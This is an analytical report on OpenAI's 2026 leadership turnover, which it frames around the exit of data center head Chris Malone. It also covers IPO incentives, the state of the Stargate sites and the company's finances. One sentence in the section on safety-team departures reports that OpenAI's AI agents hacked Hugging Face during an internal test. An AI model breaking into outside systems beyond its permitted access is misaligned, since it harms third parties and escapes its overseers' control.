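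But Malone stayed through the whole period when OpenAI relied most on rented servers. He left after OpenAI announced the Georgia campus and in the same week as the Ohio lease, when a data center designer had more to do than at any time since 2025. If the turn to the cloud had disappointed him, he would have had more reason to leave in the spring. Strategy could still have played a part if he wanted to lead the revived projects and OpenAI chose someone else. That would combine the two explanations and fit the dates well, but no source reports that he asked to lead them.

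**Vested shares.** Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares, which the employee earns, or "vests", over several years. The Next Web suggests that people who survive an intense construction program tend to leave once this has happened. As a general observation it is plausible, but Malone's contract is not public. On a four-year schedule, which is common in the industry, he would have earned only about a third of his shares:

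17 months ÷ 48 months = 35 percent

For each $10 million of shares that OpenAI originally granted him, he would have kept about $3.5 million and given up $6.5 million. At the time, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and had just told its staff that it would sell shares to the public by 2027. The shares were therefore a reason to stay, unless OpenAI had agreed to a much faster vesting schedule, as companies sometimes do for senior hires, or a new employer made up the loss.

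Hess sees Malone's exit as an example of how hard it is for AI companies to keep skilled people, even with large pay packages. The three Stargate leaders who left in April were reportedly going to Meta, where Malone must still have had contacts.

But this is evidence about the market rather than about Malone. The press named the three leaders' new employer within a day, but no outlet had named one for Malone by 1 September, a week after the news about him. He may have accepted an offer without disclosing it, or he may not have had one.

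Gizmodo jokes that anyone with Malone's job title would have been tempted to leave, citing a Heatmap poll in which 75 percent of the public opposed data centers in their area. OpenAI's projects faced growing hostility that summer, but there is no sign that Malone dealt with residents or county officials. In a 2023 talk that Gizmodo found, he said he had worked on energy efficiency for computers and data centers for almost 20 years.

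## 2026: the other departures and whether they amount to an exodus

Malone's exit attracted attention partly because many senior people had already left OpenAI that year. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had announced their departures about two weeks earlier. Whether this was an exodus depends on who counts as an executive and how many executives a company like OpenAI would normally lose.

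### Who left

The table lists fourteen people who left between April and August 2026. Most dates are those of the announcement or the first report. A dash means the main reports on the departures don't give that detail.

| Date | Name and post | Time in post | Stated reason | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | Under 2 years | Recovery from cancer | Gary Briggs, temporarily |
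| 17 April | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science, earlier chief product officer | Under 2 years at OpenAI | OpenAI moved his unit's work to other teams | Nobody |
| 17 April | Bill Peebles, head of the Sora video app | — | None, but OpenAI had dropped Sora | Nobody |
| 17 April | Srinivas Narayanan, chief technology officer for business applications | 3 years at OpenAI | Family | — |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | 5 months | — | — |
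| July | Fidji Simo, head of products and business | About 1 year, including 3 months of leave | Chronic illness | Greg Brockman, with Jason Kwon and Sarah Friar |
| July | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety | — | Reorganization | An executive in charge of both research and safety |
| July | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | — | — | — |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams | — | — | — |
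| By 10 August | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Under 1 year | None | — |
| 11 August | Brad Lightcap, head of special projects | 4 months, after 4 years as COO | To "start something new" | Dresser had taken over most of his COO work in April |
| 13 August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | 8 months | "Other opportunities" | Dali Rajic |
| Week of 17 August | Chris Malone, head of data centers | 17 months | None | Uday Ruddarraju, Brent Mayo and Spas Lazarov |
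| Late August | Kaylin Voss, head of sales in the Americas | 5 months | None, but she returned to Salesforce | — |

By December, Malone's former manager, Sachin Katti, had left too.

Two of the fourteen gave up their posts because they were ill. When Simo went on medical leave in April, she expected to be away for a few weeks, according to Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that her condition worsened and that she became a part-time adviser in July. Rouch hoped to return in a different role if her health allowed. Their exits left large gaps in management, but they are not evidence that people wanted to leave OpenAI.

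Three others had led units or products that OpenAI closed or merged. A spokesperson said the company was moving the work of Weil's science unit into its model, product and infrastructure groups (Quartz, 2026). Peebles had led Sora, which OpenAI had already shut down. In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) links Heidecke's exit to the company's July move to put safety and research under one executive. All three may have chosen to leave, but their old jobs no longer existed in the same form.

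Narayanan wrote that he wanted to spend time with his family, including his ageing parents in India, and LatestLY cites sources who said his decision to leave had nothing to do with Weil's and Peebles's departures. His exit looked like part of the same reorganization because he announced it on the same day they announced theirs.

In April, Lightcap moved from COO to special projects, which included a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). He left four months later, so a list of departures that includes both events counts him twice.

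Dresser is the clearest case of a replacement, because OpenAI named her successor on the day it announced her exit. Voss resigned to return to her former employer. The other five, Zoph, Achiam, Agarwal, Bakalar and Malone, are hard to classify without a stated reason.

Some of these exits probably led to others. When Simo went on medical leave, the company's memo gave the product teams to Brockman and most of Lightcap's duties to Dresser, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Dresser was then doing part of two other people's jobs as well as her own. Brockman took over the sales organization in early July, after Simo stepped down for good, and hired Rajic to run it. Voss, who had worked under Dresser, resigned about a week after her. At least three exits in the sales and business teams followed the reorganization.

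### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the departures range from seven to thirteen, although they cover much the same months.

| Count | Period | Total | Whom it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 智东西, a Chinese technology site | April to 13 July | 11 exits and 2 changes of role | Simo, Heidecke, Achiam, Weil, Peebles, Narayanan, Joanne Jang of OpenAI Labs, three Stargate leaders and one more |
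| The Next Web, on Dresser | April to 13 August | 10 | Dresser, Lightcap, Weil, Simo, Rouch, Peebles, Heidecke, Bakalar and two it doesn't name |
| Business Insider | January to 21 August | 13 | Not given in TechRadar's summary |
| The Next Web, on Malone | April to late August | 7 | Malone, Weil, Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, the head of safety and one it doesn't name |
| Outlook Business | April to 26 August | 8 | Malone, Lightcap, Dresser, Simo and four people who left in April |

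智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) is the only one of these lists known to include the three Stargate leaders who left for Meta in April. Its two changes of role are presumably Lightcap's and that of the chief financial officer, Friar, who had reportedly lost influence over some financial decisions but was still in her post in August.

The Next Web gave conflicting counts of the departures. *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* lists Dresser as the tenth senior person to leave since April, which would make Malone at least the eleventh. But about two weeks later, the same outlet counted seven "gone or replaced", including Malone, and identified only six of them. The lower figure probably counts only the best-known names, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI lost fewer people than others had reported.

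According to TechRadar, Business Insider had counted thirteen senior departures by 21 August. Malone is the fourteenth, because that count almost certainly did not include him. He had left by then or was just leaving, but the press did not report it until the following week. The table above also lists thirteen people without Malone. The match may be a coincidence, since Business Insider could have counted different people. For example, it could have included a Stargate leader and left out Voss, whose resignation became public only around that date.

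A wider definition that includes Jang, the three Stargate leaders and Keith Heyde, who had directed the search for data center sites, raises the total to the end of August from fourteen to nineteen. Counting only changes in the C-suite, the executives whose titles begin with "chief", gives a much lower number. The Next Web's *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce* cites Fortune's finding that Rajic's appointment was the fifth such change in a year.

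Malone would not be on that shorter list. TechRadar notes that he was among the least senior people in the longer counts, since he reported to a vice president.

### How high the rate is

A total says little without a time period and a number of posts to compare it with. Fourteen exits in the first eight months of the year correspond to:

14 ÷ 8 × 12 = 21 exits a year

The annual rate depends on when the count begins. All fourteen people left from April onwards, so counting only those five months gives about 34 departures a year. The full eight months are the fairer basis, because starting the count just as people begin to leave will make any company look unstable.

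The number of senior posts at OpenAI is not public. The table shows how much it matters, with the average stay calculated as one divided by the annual rate:

| Senior posts | Share leaving each year | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53 percent | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 21 percent | 4.8 years |
| 133 | 16 percent | 6.3 years |

The last row shows the size at which OpenAI would match a common benchmark. *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (Kaplan and Minton, 2012) found that 15.8 percent of chief executives at large US companies left or lost their posts each year from 1992 to 2007, including through takeovers and bankruptcies. The comparison is rough because the study covers only chief executives, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, stayed.

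This comparison should include the people who left because of illness or for their families, since the 15.8 percent benchmark also includes chief executives who left because of illness. Excluding Rouch, Simo and Narayanan would lower OpenAI's rate to 16.5 exits a year, or 16.5 percent of 100 posts, which is close to the benchmark.

If the count includes people at Malone's level, OpenAI may well have 100 or more comparable posts, since it had thousands of employees, about 1,200 of them in Dresser's organization alone. On that basis, the company lost senior staff somewhat faster than large companies lose their chief executives.

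Turnover is higher at the very top. Assuming the C-suite has 10 to 15 posts, as at most large companies, five changes in a year is a rate of 33 to 50 percent, two to three times the benchmark. Rouch and Simo probably account for two of the five, but even without them the rate would be 20 to 30 percent. One or two people more or less would change these percentages a lot, so they support the claim that turnover at the top is unusual but don't measure it precisely.

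Young companies change leaders more often than established ones. Noam Wasserman (2008) analysed 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old. If they left the role at a constant rate, about 21 percent of those remaining did so each year. Fewer than a quarter were still in charge when their company went public. These companies were much smaller than OpenAI, but they show that investors in a company approaching a listing should expect new managers.

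The closest comparison is OpenAI's own past. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that at least 12 senior executives left in 2025. At that pace, eight people would have left in the first eight months of 2026, but fourteen did. Part of the difference may come from the counting, because the two totals are from different outlets and the 2025 figure is a minimum. The increase is probably real, but departures were already high in 2025. Only two of the company's eleven co-founders, Altman and Brockman, remained in April 2026.

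The articles that count OpenAI's exits give single cases for rival AI labs, not totals. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, notes that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the same week that Lightcap announced his exit. Zoph left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned in early 2026, and then left again. People evidently move often within the industry, but these examples can't show whether OpenAI loses more of them than its competitors do.

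### The case that it is unusual

How long people stayed is better evidence than how many left, because it doesn't depend on the number of posts. Dresser, Voss, Zoph and Bakalar all left within a year of starting, and Voss and Zoph stayed only five months. A company that loses four of fourteen senior people this quickly has probably hired badly, changed its plans soon after hiring them, or made the work hard to bear.

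Each of these has some support. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) cites critics and former employees who describe a "pressure cooker" culture of quick hiring and firing. Current and former staff told Fortune that they found the constant change exhausting, and one source wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 to 18 months or would burn out like many others.

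The exits were also concentrated in a few teams. Four people with responsibility for safety or ethics left within about six weeks in July and August. Wired reported that the teams working to align OpenAI's most powerful models, or make them behave as intended, were in the middle of a messy reorganization. Shortly after Heidecke's exit was reported, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Nobody has shown that the incident caused any of the exits. But losing four experienced people from one area at such a time matters more than losing four from unrelated departments.

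Several of the senior executives who left were women. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, discusses four women OpenAI had recruited over about two years: Simo, Friar, Rouch and Dresser. Only Friar still held her original post. Hinchliffe points out that two of the three exits were due to illness, which the company could not control, although men replaced all three.

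Outlook Business reports that some investors had raised concerns about the pace of departures before the IPO, the company's first sale of shares to the public. They had reason to worry because Lightcap had built much of the early organization, including its finance and legal teams, and Dresser had been responsible for the revenue that was supposed to justify the share price.

### Brockman's reply

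Brockman told reporters that the exits were not "actually that atypical". He said the main difference between OpenAI and other organizations is that OpenAI gets so much attention that "every departure gets scrutinized". Outlook Business says he made the remark to CNBC, but TechRadar says it was to The Wall Street Journal. An OpenAI spokesperson also called the number of leadership changes normal for a fast-growing company.

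Brockman has a point about the longer lists. Few companies would make international news by losing a regional head of sales or a head of data centers. Bakalar's unannounced exit became public only because the Financial Times found out about it. If journalists watched other companies as closely, they would find more departures there too, and OpenAI's total would look less exceptional.

The argument is weaker for the top posts. The exit of a COO or head of marketing makes the business news at any large company, so closer attention can't be the main reason for OpenAI's high rate of departures at that level. Attention also doesn't explain why several people stayed less than a year. Brockman also had an obvious interest in reassuring investors.

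### Strategy or a revolving door

Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (14 August 2026) offers another explanation, that strategy drove the recent changes more than the "revolving door" that has come to define the wider AI talent market. In a revolving door, people leave because a rival offers them more or because they want to start something themselves. Axios instead describes OpenAI's leaders as deciding what kind of company they wanted and changing the managers to suit.

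Axios attributes this plan to Brockman, who had spent the previous year on compute and models and was now involved in every level of the business. One of its sources said he wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to companies. Another described the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

TechRadar quotes the first part of Axios's explanation and then writes that Brockman "has denied this". That is confusing, because Brockman's remark about the spotlight disputed that OpenAI loses an unusual number of people, whereas Axios was explaining why they left, so both could be right. In public, Brockman came close to agreeing with Axios when he presented Dresser's replacement as a response to changes in how customers use AI.

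Axios's explanation fits some of the exits well. OpenAI replaced Dresser with a specialist in selling software to large companies and hired a recruiting firm to rebuild the sales staff. Dropping Sora and dissolving the science unit were also decisions about priorities. But the explanation doesn't cover Rouch, Simo or Narayanan, and it appeared before anyone outside the company knew about Malone. It partly fits his case, because OpenAI had reorganized his team and divided his work, but why he left is unknown.

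The claim about underperformance is weaker. It comes from one unnamed person, and the sales figures don't obviously support it. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026), published a day earlier, reported that annualized revenue from business customers had risen 32 percent in July alone, and that Dresser had helped the company catch up with the competition. The number of businesses using OpenAI's products had doubled in a year. She may still have been the wrong person for the next stage, particularly as Anthropic's total revenue had just overtaken OpenAI's, but that wouldn't mean she had failed at what the company originally asked her to do.

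### How the IPO affects who stays

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission review a company's draft prospectus, which describes its business and risks to investors, before the public can read it. OpenAI had originally aimed to list its shares that year, but in August Friar told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. The company had reportedly considered waiting until 2027 in the hope of being valued at $1 trillion, up from $852 billion in its latest deals.

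A planned listing can lead managers to leave. The prospectus has to name the company's main executives, and a change soon after publication worries investors, so a company that wants to replace somebody has good reason to do it before then. It may also prefer people who have dealt with public shareholders. Rajic had been a senior manager at Zscaler, a listed security company, and had helped present the software company AppDynamics to investors before its planned IPO. An executive who doesn't want to spend two years explaining quarterly results might also leave before the prospectus is published.

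A stock market listing can also encourage employees to stay, because it lets them sell their shares easily. The incentive is stronger for those with more unvested shares, which they would lose by leaving.

Lightcap had been at OpenAI for eight years and had probably earned most of his early shares long before. Dresser was in the opposite position. On a common four-year schedule, her eight months would have earned her this much:

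8 months ÷ 48 months = 17 percent

If her contract also required a full year of service before any shares vested, as many do, she would have earned none. TechCentral.ie mentions that she may have forfeited substantial pay. The terms of her contract and any severance agreement are not public, but under ordinary terms the prospect of an IPO should have given Dresser, Voss and Zoph a stronger reason to stay than anyone else in the table. Their departures suggest that either the company wanted them to go or they had a strong reason of their own to leave.

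OpenAI also weakened the hold of the IPO by letting employees sell shares in advance. It completed a $7 billion tender offer, in which investors buy shares directly from staff. Two former employees told Forlini that many people had made around $10 million from such sales, including some who were not in leadership positions. At most 700 people could have received that much from a $7 billion offer:

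$7 billion ÷ $10 million = 700

Waiting for the listing had already become much less important to them, and the delay made it less important still. Insiders usually can't sell shares for about six months after an IPO, so someone who wanted to leave in August 2026 but waited to sell after a mid-2027 listing would have had to stay about 16 months longer.

The larger wave of exits may come after the listing. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared US companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Because the two groups might differ in quality, he used movements of the Nasdaq stock index shortly after each filing, which affect whether a company goes ahead but have little to do with how good its research is. The companies that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable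 patents, though these companies also attracted new inventors. The study concerns researchers rather than executives, and OpenAI's tender offers may already have prompted some exits that would otherwise have followed the listing.

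## September to December 2026: the new leadership and the state of the projects

On 14 October 2026, about eight weeks after Malone left, OpenAI put its compute and infrastructure work under one executive, Uday Ruddarraju, who had been chief technology officer for compute since July. Sachin Katti, who had overseen infrastructure and managed Malone, announced the same day that he was leaving "to build something new".

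In *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*, Kumar (2026) reports that Katti's last day would be 15 November and that he would stay on as an adviser. Katti didn't describe the new venture, but he probably meant another start-up, since he had already co-founded Kumu Networks, which develops radio technology, and Uhana, whose software monitors mobile networks.

Malone and Katti, the executive he reported to, left within about three months of each other. In March, OpenAI had reorganized its compute staff into three groups with four leaders, all under Katti. At least three of those five people (Katti, Malone and Peter Hoeschele) had left by mid-November. 新浪网's *入职约1年：OpenAI基础设施与AI算力负责人卡蒂离职* (2026) also lists David Robinson, who led the safety systems team, among the recent exits. The departures of Katti and Robinson raised the number of senior people who had left since April from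 fourteen to at least sixteen.

Katti gave a reason and a month's notice, and a spokesperson named his successor at once, whereas OpenAI confirmed only that Malone had left. The difference between the two infrastructure exits doesn't prove that Malone left on bad terms, because Katti was more senior and OpenAI's suppliers needed to know who they would be dealing with.

### Ruddarraju's record and his larger job

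Ruddarraju moved from India to the United States in 2011 for a master's degree at the University of Minnesota, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad’s Ruddarraju from CBIT is OpenAI Compute CTO* (2026). His best-known work before OpenAI was at Elon Musk's xAI, where he ran infrastructure until July 2025. Constantin reports that Ruddarraju worked there on the training run for the Grok 3 model, which used 100,000 AI chips.

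That was among the largest clusters of its time, but it was small next to what he took over at OpenAI. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the average implied by OpenAI's 2025 figures and probably too high for xAI's older chips, it would have needed:

100,000 chips × 2.5 kilowatts = 250 megawatts

This is about a fifth of the Abilene campus and 3 percent of the one in Ohio. Ruddarraju had shown that he could get a very large cluster working. There is less evidence in his record of how well he could do the slower work of developing a campus, such as arranging for new power plants or persuading a county to approve the site.

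Ruddarraju also took on the contracts. He told Bloomberg that Katti had done "an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships" and that he himself would now have to spend more time on them. Katti's farewell post names nine partners: Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division, Cerebras and CoreWeave. OpenAI depends on companies like these for chips or servers, and on others for its buildings, so the head of its compute work has to negotiate as well as engineer. Katti's advice should help with the handover, and the business leaders under him kept their jobs.

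Richard Ho, who leads the design of OpenAI's own chips, took over one part of Katti's work, GPT-Infra. Katti had run this new business, which uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as designing semiconductors, since July. He wrote that it had gone from an idea to a business with customers in three months.

Katti took on a second job in July, the same month OpenAI promoted Ruddarraju, a deputy with a strong technical background who was taking over more of Katti's original job. OpenAI may already have been preparing for the change, but Katti could equally have needed the help because GPT-Infra took up his time.

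Constantin also confirms that Ruddarraju was the chief technology officer whom The Next Web had treated as unnamed in August.

### Malone's next job and his old title

Malone's next employer, if he has one, does not appear to be public. This is not very informative after 15 weeks, since senior engineers can take months off between jobs and don't have to announce a new one. Constantin, citing Data Center Dynamics, lists Keith Heyde among the people who went to Meta with Hoeschele; earlier reports had named Anuj Saharan instead. If that is right, two of the three managers who led OpenAI's site search and data center teams in 2025 went to Meta. Malone had worked at Meta for nearly five years, but there is no evidence that he returned.

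OpenAI also seems to have left Malone's title vacant. The October change made Ruddarraju responsible for everything Malone had done and much else, but Ruddarraju's title is still broader than data centers. Spas Lazarov and Brent Mayo had also taken over parts of Malone's work. Of the two, Lazarov is the closest to a successor on design, and Mayo on construction.

### Progress at the sites

The table compares the dates OpenAI or its partners had given by August with the latest status. As before, a question mark means the date is inferred from a general statement about several sites.

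| Site | Date given by August | Latest status | Sign of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Already in use | In use, with construction continuing | None |
| Shackelford County, Texas | About 2028 (?) | Under construction; first building due by the end of 2026 and the rest by 2028 | None |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | About 2028 (?) | Under construction in September; large capacity projected for late 2028 | None |
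| Port Washington, Wisconsin | About 2028 (?) | No newer date | Unknown |
| Milam County, Texas | About March 2027 | No newer date | Unknown |
| Michigan | — | No newer date | Unknown |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 2028 to 2032 | County approved the site plan in November | None |
| Pike County, Ohio | 2028 to 2032 | No newer date | Unknown |

The best independent evidence is for New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, last updated on 17 September, lists the site as under construction and projects that it will hold computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028. The H100 is an older chip used here as a unit of measurement, and the site will need far fewer newer chips. The projection fits the partners' plan to invest over three years. However, Epoch AI made it only about a month after Malone left, so it is better evidence of the project's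 progress under him than of what happened afterwards.

The information on Shackelford County is more recent but weaker. Ad Valorem's *Frontier Gigawatt Buildout* (2026), an investment newsletter of 27 October, takes its dates from a September article in Business Insider. The developer, Vantage, broke ground in late 2025 and plans ten buildings with 1.4 GW of capacity for more than $25 billion. That comes to:

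$25 billion ÷ 1.4 GW = about $18 billion per GW

This is in the middle of the $10 billion to $25 billion range estimated above for a data center without chips. Vantage is due to hand over the first building by the end of December, which is the campus's first deadline and the next one at any of the sites.

In Abilene, servers are running in some buildings while others are still under construction. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks the campus first among the data center projects under construction in Texas. Some of that work may be for Microsoft, which took over the expansion that OpenAI had turned down. As Abilene shows, a site can be operating and still be unfinished. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, Epoch AI counted 76 of the 96 large AI sites it tracked as operating on 18 November and 20 as under construction,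 but many of the 76 are presumably still growing.

The lack of newer dates for the other sites is weak evidence that they are on schedule, because developers have little reason to announce a delay before they have to. Utilities and contractors usually know about a delay before anyone else outside the company. Milam County will be the first real test of a data center that OpenAI designed.

OpenAI's own summary of its progress counts contracts. In his farewell post, Katti wrote that the company had "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity", and he named Ohio, Portsmouth, Georgia and Amazon's Trainium chips. Portsmouth is the name of the former uranium plant at the Ohio campus, so the first two entries probably refer to the same project. Ohio and Georgia are enough to support the claim:

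8 GW + about 2.7 GW = about 10.7 GW for the computers

None of this will be available before 2028. Some headlines make the total look even larger. The 10-gigawatt figure in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) is for the Ohio power plants rather than the computers.

No partner appears to have canceled any of the eight sites between September and early December, and no company appears to have given OpenAI another guarantee on the scale of Nvidia's $105 billion.

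### Why Malone's exit is unlikely to have slowed them yet

If one of these sites turned out to be late, Malone's exit would be an unlikely cause so soon. Katti estimates that a data center takes three years to build, and Malone left only 15 weeks ago. Builders spent the autumn working from designs, permits and equipment orders they already had.

A project also has to wait for whichever part comes last:

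Opening date = the latest of the dates when power, building and chips are ready

One person's exit delays a site's opening only if that person's part of the work is, or becomes, the last to finish. For example, a site might expect its building in March 2028, its chips in April and its power in June. If the loss of a senior designer delays the building by two months, it will be ready in May and the site will still open in June. If the transmission line is two months late, the site will open in August.

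Getting power is probably the slowest part of building most of OpenAI's sites. The Ohio campus needs at least 9.2 GW of new gas plants. A large gas turbine produces roughly half a gigawatt, so SoftBank and SB Energy need about 18 of them, and other power companies and data center developers are ordering the same machines. OpenAI's data center engineers can do little to shorten the wait for turbines.

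Industrial Info Resources reports a new moratorium on data center approvals in Texas and expects it to have little effect on current construction. That would spare the Abilene and Shackelford County sites, which are already under construction, but the moratorium would be a serious obstacle to another campus in the state. In Georgia, Effingham County's commissioners postponed a decision on their own moratorium when they approved OpenAI's site plan.

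Public opinion makes such measures more likely. In a Pew survey that ended in August, 54 percent of American adults thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January, according to AIAIAI.FYI. OpenAI evidently sees this as a problem for its plans. *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported in early November that the company hoped a different name would win people over. A new name seems unlikely to satisfy the residents of Effingham County, who objected mainly to the secrecy.

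The trade press describes similar limits across the industry. *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase* (Vincent, 2026) points to capital, power and "the right to build". Published two months later, Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) names access to power, customer commitments and increasingly complicated financing as the factors shaping new projects.

Malone's absence could still affect the projects. The Georgia design was unfinished in July, and the Ohio campus is designed around chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered. A mistake in the cooling or power systems that an experienced engineer would have caught may not become apparent until technicians install the servers in 2028. By then it will be hard to say whether Malone would have prevented it, because Lazarov had taken over data center engineering before Malone left.

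Comparing sites would reveal more about the cause of delays than looking at any single delay. If only the sites that OpenAI designs or helps to design (Milam County, Georgia and Ohio) run late, turnover among its engineers becomes a plausible explanation. If all the sites run late, a shared cause, such as a shortage of electrical equipment, is more likely. The comparison is imperfect because SB Energy builds both the Milam County and Ohio sites and could be responsible for delays at either.

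Katti's exit could have an effect sooner, because OpenAI still had to find partners to pay for the Georgia campus, which depends on negotiation rather than engineering. A new leader still learning the commercial side might take longer to reach an agreement, although prospective partners probably care more about OpenAI's finances than about who is in charge.

### Paying for the capacity

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for at least part of the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. This was about 20 percent below the company's internal target, which implies a target of around $62.5 billion.

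A second report supports this figure. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on foreign press reports, recalls that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Growing steadily from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have put it here after two of the three months:

$50 billion × 1.4^(2/3) = about $62.6 billion

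Annualized revenue is an informal measure that projects sales from a short period over a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Two flat months are also too few to establish a trend. Annualized revenue had grown by almost half in the previous quarter, and OpenAI says it is still "rapidly growing".

The losses are clearer, though reports differ on their size. The Next Web gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, often including shares given to employees, which could explain the $2.6 billion difference. By either measure, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

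OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which is 80 percent more than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has a large reserve. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash or can quickly become cash, it would last:

$130 billion ÷ $40 billion a year = 3.25 years

That would be enough to reach early 2030, but only if the yearly shortfall stays at $40 billion. On the lower of the two spending paths calculated above, compute spending rises from $50 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2028, when the first Ohio leases should begin. If revenue were still $50 billion then, OpenAI would be $55 billion short before paying any salaries. Its growth rate doesn't have to recover from the autumn immediately, but revenue must more than double by 2028 to cover compute alone.

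Investors have become more careful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion, according to Huxiu, and the round was still open in December. The $10 billion difference would have covered only three months of losses at the rate forecast for 2027, so the smaller round won't stop construction by itself. It matters more as a sign of what investors might pay at the IPO.

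The caution seems to be about OpenAI rather than AI in general. Its rival Anthropic raised $81 billion in its own IPO in November, as Landymore notes, and its shares were trading 45 percent above their issue price in early December.

OpenAI's partners are affected too. On 4 December, when the news about OpenAI's revenue came out, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12 percent and Nvidia's fell 8 percent, although Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. CoreWeave borrows to build capacity that OpenAI rents, and lenders will charge it more if they doubt its biggest customers.

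The Ohio campus is the most exposed, because Nvidia's guarantee gives lenders little protection during construction. They have to believe that OpenAI will be able to pay its rent in 2028 and beyond. Two months of flat revenue probably won't change their minds, but a flat year could delay the campus far more than the loss of any manager. A flat year would also postpone the credit rating that would allow Nvidia's guarantee to end.

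### The prospectus

OpenAI had not published its IPO prospectus by early December 2026. It had announced its confidential filing in June because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Greg Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready for the listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes narrows this to the first half of that year.

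OpenAI has therefore made no public filing that covers its dependence on key people or the compute it has promised to buy. US rules require a company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it begins its roadshow, the meetings at which it presents the shares to investors. A roadshow usually takes a week or two, so to list at the end of June 2027, OpenAI would have to publish its prospectus by early June.

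An OpenAI prospectus is unlikely to mention Malone. Most technology companies list the loss of senior staff as a risk, but often in standard language that names only the founders or the chief executive. The section on large payment commitments should be more useful. It could show how much of its announced capacity OpenAI must pay for regardless, how much it can cancel or postpone, and what it would owe Nvidia if the guarantee in Ohio were used.
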